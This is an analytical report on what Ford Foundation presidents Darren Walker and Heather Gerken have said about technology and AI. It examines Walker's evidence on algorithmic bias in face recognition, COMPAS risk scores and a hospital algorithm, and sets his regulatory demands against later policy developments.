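# What Ford Foundation leaders have said about artificial intelligence and technology

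## Who speaks for the Ford Foundation, and why do they talk about technology?

The Ford Foundation is a private American foundation based in New York, with ten regional offices abroad. It is one of the largest private grantmakers in the world and funds nonprofit organizations, mostly for work on inequality, civil rights and democracy. Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, reported that it had an $18 billion endowment and more than 2,300 grantees. A spokesperson expected it to make about $700 million in grants for 2027.

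The Ford Foundation is not affiliated with the Ford Motor Company, which runs a separate corporate charity. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, chartered the foundation in 1936 with a gift of $25,000, and bequests from both men later made it the largest in the world. Relations with the family then soured. Henry Ford II resigned from the board in 1976, and no other Ford served as a trustee until 2019. Walker and Ford (2024) told this history in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended their ... estrangement*.

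Most of the Ford Foundation's public statements about technology have come from two presidents. Darren Walker, president from 2013 to 2025, has a law degree from the University of Texas, helped run a community development organization in Harlem in the 1990s, and was a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation before he came to Ford, according to the Ford Foundation's *Darren Walker Releases The Idea of America*. Heather Gerken, who succeeded him in November 2025, is a scholar of elections and constitutional law who litigated voting rights cases and was dean of Yale Law School from 2017 to 2025, according to her biography on the foundation's website. Both trained as lawyers, and neither biography lists a job in technology. That probably helps explain why Walker took his model for what Ford should do about technology from the law.

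### Whose words count as Ford's

Some statements commit the foundation much more than others. Walker's open letters to grantees commit it the most, because he used them to announce decisions about money and staff that the trustees had backed. Fact sheets from the grant programs commit it almost as much. They have no named author, but they set out budgets and aims in the foundation's name.

Signed essays in outside journals are harder to attribute to either Walker or the foundation, because he wrote in them as an individual with opinions and then, a paragraph later, as the head of an organization describing its grants. Co-written op-eds are even further from official Ford statements. In a March 2023 Washington Post op-ed about AI, Walker and Hemant Taneja introduced themselves with the words "One of us is a venture capitalist, the other a philanthropist". Taneja was the venture capitalist,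 and nothing he agreed to there bound Ford. Fortune, which published Walker's piece on the Ford family, prints a notice under its commentaries that the opinions belong solely to their authors.

Press releases usually come from several foundations at once, so a quotation in one probably reflects what all the partners could accept. Leaders speak more freely in interviews. Walker told Time in July 2024 that he wished he had "started earlier on the question of philanthropy and AI", by which he meant how AI could make grantmaking more efficient and how it would affect grantees without the time or money to look into it.

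Ford's staff and grantees also write about technology. The main example is *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology*, a Ford-sponsored series in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that is credited to "Multiple Contributors". Its unsigned introduction describes Ford's technology program in Ford's terms, so it can reasonably be read as the program's account of itself. The articles represent the views of the people who wrote them.

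### How technology entered the strategy

Ford was funding work on technology before Walker had a strategy for it. *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025) traces one of its efforts to 2011, when the foundation set up a regular meeting of civil rights, privacy and technology groups. In February 2015 Ford joined the Knight, MacArthur, Open Society and Mozilla foundations in the NetGain Partnership, an alliance to support digital rights, the term used in the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative to build a stronger digital society*.

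Four months later Walker announced that Ford would organize all its work around inequality. He meant the word broadly, to cover influence, access and respect as well as income. His staff in 11 offices had looked for what drives inequality in their regions and had come back with much the same five answers, which he listed in the Ford Foundation's letter of June 2015:

- cultural narratives that undermine fairness and tolerance
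- unequal access to government decisions and resources
- prejudice against women and minorities
- economic rules that magnify unequal opportunity
- failure to invest in public goods such as education

Technology is not one of the five drivers, but "Internet Freedom" is one of the six program areas that were supposed to act on them. At the time, *Ford shifts grant making to focus entirely on inequality*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, described access to technology as one of the things Ford now counted as unequal. That is narrower than seeing technology as a cause of inequality, because it covers people who lack the internet but not the harm that the systems themselves can do to people who have it.

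The second view emerged gradually. In November 2015, when Walker cut 35 initiatives to 15 lines of work, he mentioned NetGain in the foundation's follow-up letter only as an example of good collaboration. In June 2016, in the foundation's *Putting FordForward into action*, he gave a reason for investing in technologists: technology affected every area of society and could help Ford wherever it worked. He was still treating technology mostly as a tool. By January 2021 the emphasis had reversed. *Technology & Society*, a two-page Ford fact sheet, opens with the charge that technology and the internet have "exacerbated inequality", then cites discriminatory advertising for housing and jobs and biased algorithms that send more police into communities of color. The program wanted the internet designed and governed as a public good, a remedy linked to the fifth driver of 2015.

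### Public interest technology

Ford decided to build what is called public interest technology. The unsigned text in the Stanford Social Innovation Review defines it as an interdisciplinary approach that requires people to design, deploy and regulate technology "in a responsible and equitable way". Its practitioners include engineers, scientists, community organizers and activists. They are supposed to put the groups that technology has historically targeted or neglected at the center of their work.

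The definition comes with a question, "good for who?", to put to the many companies and charities that say they make technology for good. For example, a program that helps a hospital decide how much pain medication patients need might save time and be right on average, but still assign less medication to Black patients than to white patients in the same condition. A reviewer who asked who benefits would break the results down by group and find the problem, rather than approve the program based on its average.

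This is a useful habit when inspecting a system. It helps less with deciding what to do when a system benefits one badly off group at the expense of another, or when most people gain and a few lose. It also sets no clear boundary around the field. Knodel and her two co-authors, who did their study as practitioners at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, concluded that the field was "defined and plagued by its expansiveness". They cite an earlier survey in which about 58 percent of the practitioners did not think of themselves as technologists. They also report a perception that the label is top-down and "funder-driven", which is awkward for a movement meant to start from the communities affected.

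Walker's definition in *Deprogramming Implicit Bias* (2024), an essay for the journal Daedalus, follows the series text almost phrase for phrase. It even includes the same question, which he corrected to "Good for whom?" On this subject, at least, the president's signed essay and the program's unsigned text express the same position.

### The precedent of public interest law

Walker argues that a foundation can create such a field because Ford has done it before, with public interest law. Public interest lawyers represent people who could not otherwise pay for a lawyer, or bring cases meant to change the law for a whole group. In 2016 he compared Ford's plans for technology with what it had done for this "nascent field" in the 1960s. In 2024 he wrote that public interest law, the "ideological ancestor" of public interest technology, did not exist in the early 1960s but was flourishing when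 he left law school in the mid-1980s. He concluded that time, money and collaboration could do the same again.

The fullest account of what Ford did is Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* (2018), a memo that the Ford Foundation itself commissioned. From the late 1960s Ford worked on several parts of the problem at once:

- It paid for three studies that made the economic case for public interest law and worked out how to finance it.
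- It founded organizations to litigate for particular groups, among them the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Native American Rights Fund.
- It paid for clinics in law schools, where students took on real clients.
- It supported pilot legal aid programs, which became a model for a federal program that employed lawyers for the poor.

Around the time of the Ford-funded studies the United States had about 92 public interest law centers. By 2000 it had more than 1,000.

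That record is impressive, though Walker simplified it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund were litigating long before Ford got involved, and legal aid societies date from the late 1800s. Ford expanded and organized existing work. The civil rights movement and, before long, federal money also helped, so the growth in the number of centers doesn't show how much was due to Ford.

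Freedman Consulting found similarities between law and technology. In both fields, the market supplied too few people for the work, public concern was already rising, and many young professionals wanted meaningful jobs. But the consultants warned that the analogy "requires nuance" and listed many differences. Lawyers are easy to identify because they need a degree and a license, while nobody certifies technologists. Lawyers learn how government works as part of their trade, but a programmer can spend a whole career without dealing with it. Law also had independent organizations ready to hire people, whereas the consultants could point to very few in technology, such as Code for America.

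Another difference, access, may matter more than any of these. A lawyer with a client and a right to enforce can start a case without the other side's permission, and a court can then order the other side to hand over documents. A technologist may suspect that a tenant-screening program is rejecting people unfairly. The relevant rights may well exist, since civil rights and product liability law already apply to AI, as Walker pointed out in 2024. But a company owns the program, and being a public interest technologist gives the technologist no right to inspect it. Walker saw the difficulty, and insisted that technology which determines people's housing, health and safety must not remain the "protected intellectual property of a few". But that requires changing who may examine these systems, which training more technologists does not do.

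Researchers can sometimes get around this obstacle by testing a system from outside, as a team at Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab did with Facebook's advertising algorithms. Technologists can also work with people who can take a case to court. One article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review series describes how Paola Villarreal, a technologist, worked with lawyers at the ACLU of Massachusetts on what became the largest dismissal of wrongful convictions in American history. Their work is the best evidence in the series for Ford's approach, and it makes public interest technology look more like a set of skills that public interest law needed than a second version of it.

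### What Ford put into it

Funding began in February 2016, when the NetGain foundations together committed $18 million to the field, according to the Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*. Walker wrote in 2024 that Ford alone had committed more than $100 million since 2016 through its Technology and Society program. The publisher of his 2025 book credits him with more than $7 billion in grantmaking since 2013, so roughly 1.5 percent of the total went to the field.

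According to the January 2021 fact sheet, the program had 118 grantees and an annual budget of $14 million, half of it for international work. A separate fund for public interest technology held $50 million for 2020 to 2022, somewhat more than the $42 million the regular budget would total over three years.

Much of the effort went into universities, following the law school example. Ford, the think tank New America and the Hewlett Foundation convened a Public Interest Technology University Network in 2019 with 21 members, according to New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology*. Walker put the membership at 63 in 2024. Membership had tripled in five years, but a university can join without changing much about how it teaches computer science. The number of graduates who went on to work in the field would be a better measure, but Walker did not give it.

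### The early essay on automation

Walker's first long statement on AI was "On the Future of Work(ers)", an essay about jobs, not public interest technology. A contemporary mailing-list copy lists him as the author and October 1, 2018 as the date, and the contents list of his later book has the same title and date.

In the essay on the Ford Foundation's website, he objected that consultants, engineers and investors led the conversation about automation and treated its outcome as inevitable, when it would depend on human decisions and on who had the power to make them. He reminded readers that union organizers had started the debate in the 1980s, and that the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, had produced a report called "The Future of Work" in 1983. Workers had since lost their place in the debate, so Ford would fund groups that organize and speak for them, such as the National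 Domestic Workers Alliance. He criticized universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a one-dimensional answer that assumed work was bound to disappear.

Walker was careful about how much he blamed on machines. American wages had stagnated for decades while profits were high, and among the reasons he named were weaker unions, the doctrine that companies exist for their shareholders, and falling public investment. This part of the essay is strong because it gives a cause for each complaint, and a government or a company could change most of those causes. His forecast is weaker. He asserted that the scale and pace of change would exceed those of past industrial revolutions, but gave no figures for either and no estimate of which jobs would go or when. The forecast is also in tension with his complaint about inevitability, because if change is coming faster than anyone can imagine,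 giving workers a say in decisions may not slow it much.

Walker reprinted the essay in *The Idea of America* (2025), a collection of 97 of his essays and speeches. Two of the titles deal with automation or AI, this essay and the Washington Post op-ed with Taneja, and both are in the part on democratic capitalism. The table of contents does not list the Daedalus essay, his most detailed treatment of algorithmic bias, and none of the book's eleven parts is about technology.

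## What did Darren Walker say AI does to inequality, and does his evidence hold?

In his 2024 Daedalus essay, Walker argued that AI spreads the prejudice already present in American institutions further and makes it harder to see. He was writing about algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how a computer system treats groups of people, often learned from past human decisions.

Walker believed that the people who build AI systems pass their biases on to what they build. Police, judges, hospitals and landlords then use the results to make decisions about people. Because a score looks objective, it "masks" the bias behind it. Designs that work get copied, a point he took from Latanya Sweeney, who heads Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab. Developers then build new systems on top of the old ones, and the original bias "recurs, repeats, and worsens". He expected this cycle to deepen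 existing inequalities and create new ones if private companies run it without oversight.

Most of Walker's evidence is short examples with a figure or a case. His argument depends mostly on three of the figures, and all three don't match the sources he cites for them.

### When does bias grow?

It is much easier to show that bias repeats than that it worsens. Suppose two neighborhoods have equal crime, but for historical reasons a city sends 60 of its 100 patrols to the first. Police record crime where they patrol, so the first neighborhood accounts for 60 percent of recorded crime. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 there again every year, so the bias will persist without growing.

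The bias grows if the department overreacts to the record, say by sending 70 patrols to the neighborhood that looks worse. That neighborhood then produces 70 percent of the next record, which seems to justify sending even more. The bias shrinks if some of the data come from a source that patrols don't affect. If half the record comes from victims' calls, which split evenly between the neighborhoods, the first neighborhood's share falls to 55 percent and then to 52.5 percent.

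Bias compounds only if a system's results change the data that later systems learn from in a way that exaggerates the original difference, and there isn't enough outside information to correct it. Walker didn't show this for any of his examples, most of which are measurements of one system at one time.

Walker's example of tenant screening comes closest to showing that AI worsens inequality. Some landlords use programs that can penalize applicants for criminal accusations that were later dropped. If police arrest the wrong person because of a bad face recognition match, the arrest could later lead a landlord to reject that person. The same people are then harmed repeatedly, even though neither program has become more biased. This is probably the best defense of the word "worsens", though Walker never connected the two systems or gave a case in which this happened. Copying a bias can also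 increase the total harm by exposing more people to it.

### Robert Williams and the 90 percent figure

Walker opened with Robert Williams, a Black office worker whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. The fullest account, the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, is one side's version, since the ACLU represented him. After someone stole watches from a Shinola store in 2018, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driver's license photo of Williams. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had not been at the store that day and had only watched the same video. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for thirty hours.

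Walker wrote that the reason for the arrest was "not a witness statement". That is misleading, because the contractor's choice of Williams from a lineup was part of the case against him. But her choice added almost nothing to the software's match. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the one in the video, so anyone comparing the video with the lineup would be likely to pick him too. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and blames it for every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology.

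Walker then claimed that Detroit's algorithm "misidentifies suspects more than 90 percent of the time". His source, Vice (2020), reported a remark that James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, made at a public meeting. Craig estimated that if officers used the technology by itself, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". He added that using it that way would violate department policy.

Craig described the permitted use in a 2023 deposition that the ACLU (2024) published. The software returns a ranked list of possible faces, often 20 or more. A trained analyst reviews them and may decide that none match. If the analyst finds a match, a second analyst and a supervisor have to agree, and even then the result is only a lead. Craig said the top-ranked photo was usually the wrong person.

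Walker therefore presented a chief's rough estimate about a forbidden use of the software as its error rate in practice. Nobody had measured that rate. The vendor, DataWorks Plus, told Vice that it kept no statistics on real-world accuracy. The 96 percent figure also doesn't compare Black and white suspects, so it can't show racial bias, because the program could be wrong equally often for both.

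Walker had better support for saying that Detroit used the technology "nearly exclusively against Black people". Vice found that 68 of the 70 searches in the first half of 2020 used a photo of a Black person, and the race of the person in the other two was apparently not identified. This is partly because most Detroit residents are Black. Craig also made the human review sound more reassuring than it was. A police captain said that the department had used face recognition in 185 cases and that detectives had found most of the matches unhelpful.

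Craig called the Williams investigation "sloppy" and testified that the policy Detroit adopted in September 2019 would have ruled out a search in a theft case. But police arrested Williams four months after the city adopted it, so the policy evidently did not lead anyone to recheck the old match.

Williams sued in 2021. The case ended in June 2024, after Walker's essay came out, and White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms:

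- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold such a lineup at all without independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- An audit will cover every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to get an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Police and prosecutors must also tell defense lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The lineup rules matter most because they address the step that made a bad lead look like proof.

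### The 77 percent figure

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Walker wrote that some of these tools are "77 percent more likely to predict" a violent offense by a Black defendant than by a white one. The number comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

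COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. For violent crime, it analyzed 4,020 people and found that Black defendants were 77.3 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score instead of a low one, after controlling for age, sex, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended.

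Walker's version differs from ProPublica's findings in several ways. ProPublica studied one tool in one county, and a medium score is a warning, not a prediction that someone will commit a violent crime. Walker also didn't mention that ProPublica controlled for criminal records. This made his claim sound weaker than it was, since a reader could suppose that different records explained the gap.

However, "77 percent" sounds larger than the gap it describes. Going by ProPublica's published coefficients, it applies to a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offenses, who did not reoffend. His chance of a medium or high score was about 10 percent if he was white and 17 percent if he was Black, which is still a serious difference. The violence score was also poor for everyone, as only 20 percent of its predictions of violent reoffending came true.

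Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalyzed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the charge of racial bias. It defended the tool by appealing to "predictive parity", which means that a given risk rating should be right equally often for each group. ProPublica's numbers for the general reoffending score largely support this defense. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. But ProPublica also found that, among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

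### Why both sides can be right

In a hypothetical example of this conflict, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and a score works equally well in both by the company's standard.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
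| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

Using correct arithmetic, a judge could call the score fair because a flag means a 60 percent chance of reoffending whichever group the defendant belongs to, and a law-abiding member of the first group could call it unfair because people like him are more than twice as likely to be flagged by mistake as law-abiding people in the other group.

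The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches and *p* the share of flags that are right, then

wrongly flagged share = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* × *c*

If *c* and *p* are the same in both groups, the wrongly flagged share must be higher in the group with the higher *b*. Suppose the developer improved the score for the first group until it wrongly flagged only 17 percent there too, or about 86 people, while still catching 300 reoffenders. A flag would then be right 78 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second, which would break the company's standard. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concluded more generally that no tool can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, except in trivial cases.

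COMPAS could still be biased. ProPublica had to count arrests, because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behavior, that group's recorded base rate is inflated, and a score can look equally accurate across groups while reproducing police bias. Walker's idea that systems learn from biased human decisions fits well here. Neither ProPublica's figures nor the company's can show how large the effect is.

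Walker did not compare the tools with what judges decide without a score, so his figure can't show whether the tools made the courts more or less fair.

### The health care algorithm

Walker's third figure comes from the best of the three studies, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published in Science in 2019. Hospitals use software to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The researchers obtained the software's risk scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically.

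At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of patients above the cutoff. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally sick, and the Black share rose to 46.5 percent.

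Walker said "disproportionately few" Black patients were referred. That is true relative to how sick they were. But they made up only about 12 percent of the sample and a larger share of referrals, so the program could seem to favor them if health was ignored.

This happened because the software predicted next year's medical costs, not illness. Its cost predictions were accurate for both groups. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. As a result, its scores understated how sick Black patients were.

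This supports half of Walker's diagnosis. Past inequality did affect the system, but apparently not because its programmers were prejudiced. The developers had excluded race from the data, and cost was reasonable to predict for a program meant partly to save money. Checking whether equally sick patients got equal scores would have helped, but training the developers to notice their own biases might not have.

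Walker also said that this one algorithm managed care for "two hundred million people". In the study, that number is an industry estimate for all such tools in the United States. This algorithm was one of the largest and affected millions of patients.

In a statement that Massive Science published, Optum defended the algorithm and said the study had "grossly mischaracterized" it. Optum argued that one health system had misused a tool for predicting costs. The tool did predict costs well, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that using predicted cost to select patients was standard across the industry, and the manufacturer replicated the study's result on 3.7 million patients nationwide.

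The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the bias by 84 percent in a test. Walker didn't mention this correction. It is awkward for his claim that bias keeps getting worse, but it fits his call for oversight, because outsiders with unusual access to the data had found the problem. Such checks may be getting easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, revisited the same problem and could identify the least biased thing to predict from the records of only 1,024 patients.

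### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Wrongful arrests linked to face recognition have continued since Walker's essay. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen in recent years. In July 2025, after a false match, US Marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint, and she spent six months in jail. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her complaint alleges that police did not corroborate the match before treating it as grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026).

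These cases show that the danger is real and not confined to Detroit. It would take error rates for each group on current software to tell whether the technology's racial gap in accuracy has narrowed, and the studies that Obermeyer and colleagues cited for worse performance on Black faces date from 2012 and 2018. Walker's main examples also leave out language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, so tests of face recognition or risk scores can't establish how they would treat tenants or job applicants.

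In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face recognition match. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. Osorio has yet to prove his claims that the department already had a rule against treating a match as an identification, similar to the one Craig described in Detroit, and that the detective failed to verify Osorio's identity.

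## What did Ford's leaders want governments, companies and investors to do?

Lawsuits like Osorio's come too late to prevent the arrest. Walker also wanted companies, regulators and investors to act earlier. He made his longest list of demands in *AI changes everything. We need new guardrails to survive it. And soon* (2023), written with Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The Washington Post published it on March 28.

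Ford's leaders expected AI to change society more than the internet had, and worried that it would spread racism and inequality. They thought businesses were releasing it to a public that might not be ready, governments were poorly equipped to regulate it, and neither seemed eager to understand the other. Some of their demands are specific enough to check against later events, while others are closer to appeals to conscience.

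### The demands in The Washington Post

Walker and Taneja wanted more openness about the data that AI systems learn from and the values built into their decisions. A hiring tool that learned from a company's past hires may repeat the company's past preferences, and someone who knew where the data came from could suspect this. But in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the main problem was the developers' choice to predict costs instead of illness, which openness about the data alone would not have revealed.

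Laws have since partly met this demand. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California passed a similar requirement the same year. Some developers, including Anthropic, also publish the principles they train their models to follow. These principles show what a company intended, but outsiders still have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

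Walker and Taneja also wanted developers to monitor their systems continuously with "algorithmic canaries", models that look for harmful content such as fake news. This is difficult when such content is rare. Suppose one post in 1,000 is fake, and a canary catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. In a million posts, it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Walker and Taneja didn't say who would have to sort through them, or whether anyone outside the company would see the results.

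They also asked for independent audits and were "heartened" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently promised to open the company's research to such audits. Companies have since partly met this demand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, tests new models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and other leading labs joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that argues for keeping the arrangement voluntary.

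But a company can stop cooperating with a voluntary program. Testing a model before release would also miss much of what worried Walker. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' records to find the bias in the hospital software, and an auditor looking for similar problems would need data from the hospitals, landlords or police departments that use the system.

The biggest demand was for a "whole-of-government effort" to regulate AI, involving Congress, the departments of Commerce and Labor, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials would need technical knowledge, but Walker and Taneja wrote, without giving a source, that a handful of companies employed more than half of American workers with AI-related PhDs. This was one reason Ford was helping to place technologists in congressional offices.

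President Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully require licenses unless an existing or new statute authorized it. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

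The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. The government therefore has more control over AI companies than it had in 2023, but the public can't read the rules. The order is aimed at cybersecurity risks, according to the Brennan Center (2026), whereas Walker was concerned with housing, policing and health care.

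The James Madison Institute warned that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. Secrecy increases that danger because a company that believes officials treated it unfairly can't point to the rule it followed.

Walker and Taneja told investors to investigate companies, plan for different scenarios and set limits before putting in money. The timing makes sense because a founder who needs money may accept a condition, such as a ban on selling face recognition to police, that she could refuse once the investor has paid. But she can also go to an investor who asks for less. Walker and Taneja hoped shared guidelines would become standard but proposed no way to enforce them.

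Ford's leaders also wanted companies using AI to retrain workers and let wages rise with productivity again. Suppose a worker produces goods worth $100 an hour and earns $60. If AI raises her output to $120 and her pay also rises 20%, to $72, the company keeps $48 instead of $40, so it gains if the AI costs less than $8 an hour. But if output per worker doubles and the company dismisses half its staff, it can double the remaining workers' pay without spending more on wages. The dismissed workers wouldn't benefit from those raises and would depend on the retraining.

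Neither demand came with a target or a date, so it is hard to tell whether companies have met them. In "On the Future of Work(ers)", Walker had wanted organized workers to have a say in automation. The op-ed recommends employee ownership and profit-sharing but never mentions unions, perhaps because he wrote it with an investor.

### Walker's case against the pause letter

Walker and Taneja did not ask anyone to stop building AI. By contrast, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated six days before their op-ed, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, and had more than 27,000 signatures by early May.

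The signatories were less patient with OpenAI than Walker and Taneja were. OpenAI had said that independent review before training future systems might be important "at some point", and the signatories replied that "that point is now".

Walker rejected a moratorium in his Daedalus essay. He wrote that a halt might deal with particular safety concerns but was unlikely to change how computer scientists and engineers learn to deal with the effects of their work on marginalized groups. He also thought an industry-imposed halt implied that the industry governed itself, which he called "simply not true" because product liability and civil rights laws already applied to AI. He wanted instead to "bring in the referees", meaning advocates and regulators who could enforce the law.

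Walker was right that a pause would not change how engineers are trained, but that is a weak reason to oppose one. Recalling a car with faulty brakes doesn't improve engineering schools either. A pause and better training are compatible, and training takes much longer to have an effect. Walker could have made the better objection that the letter never mentions discrimination.

His point about self-government doesn't fit the letter's text. The signatories wrote that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Walker's description fits only the first step, in which labs would stop voluntarily and then write shared safety rules with independent experts. In other respects the letter overlaps with his own op-ed:

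| Subject | Walker and Taneja | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | None | At least six months for systems above GPT-4 |
| Outside audits | Of developers' algorithms | Of shared safety rules, plus a certification system |
| Government | Effort across Congress and existing agencies | New authorities dedicated to AI |
| Openness | Training data and built-in values | Tracking of powerful systems and computing power, watermarks on AI output |
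| Liability | Not mentioned | For harm that AI causes |
| Workers | Retraining, wages tied to productivity | Well-funded institutions to cope with economic disruption |

Walker's appeal to existing law is stronger. He cited a joint statement on discrimination by automated systems that four federal officials issued in April 2023. A landlord who unlawfully rejects Black applicants shouldn't escape responsibility by using software to do it. But enforcement depends on who is in office, and it usually comes after the harm. Robert Williams got a settlement more than four years after his arrest. Civil rights law also doesn't address whether a model is too dangerous to train. That was the signatories' main question, because they feared systems that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control".

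Walker's two texts also conflict somewhat. He wrote in the op-ed that governments were "poorly equipped" to regulate AI, but in the essay, published less than a year later, he wrote that the referees already had the capacity and technical expertise to do it.

By September 2026 the heads of the leading labs were themselves calling for a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay on September 12 urging labs to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, paying users of the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together.

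The lawsuit supports Walker's claim that existing law applies to the industry, but it also shows that rules meant to protect consumers might stop competitors from agreeing on a safety measure. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the work did not need to wait for one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. Walker treated the time-out and the referees as alternatives, but a pause of the kind the letter described would have to include all the major labs, so it might need the government's help to be lawful.

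### The foundations' initiative of November 2023

In November 2023, Ford and nine other foundations announced they would coordinate their grants on AI. They were responding to Vice President Kamala Harris, who had named five areas of need the same day: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability for AI companies, and international rules. The group included the MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society foundations and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

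In the Ford Foundation's press release, Walker welcomed Harris's leadership and said her announcement built on "years of work by visionary Ford-supported organizations". He promised to work with other foundations "to ensure justice in AI". He did not ask the government or companies for anything specific in his statement.

In the rest of the release, the foundations said they wanted workers to shape how AI affects their jobs, which returned to the emphasis on workers' power that the op-ed had lacked. They also planned to support research on monopoly in the technology industry. They said they were together contributing more than $200 million, but did not say how much came from each foundation or how much was new. Their examples were of work already under way. Ford later joined a larger program like this, Humanity AI.

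### Buying shares in Anthropic

By the following spring, two of the ten foundations, Ford and Omidyar Network, owned shares in the AI company Anthropic. Together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation, they paid $7.5 million for just under 250,000 shares, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Ford put in $5 million and Omidyar Network $1.5 million. They bought the shares from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, which sold $884 million of Anthropic shares in the same auction. Omidyar Network said it bought just under 50,000 shares, or about $30 each. At that price, Ford's money would have bought about 167,000. ImpactAlpha, a news service that covers investing for social purposes, discloses that Ford is one of its investors.

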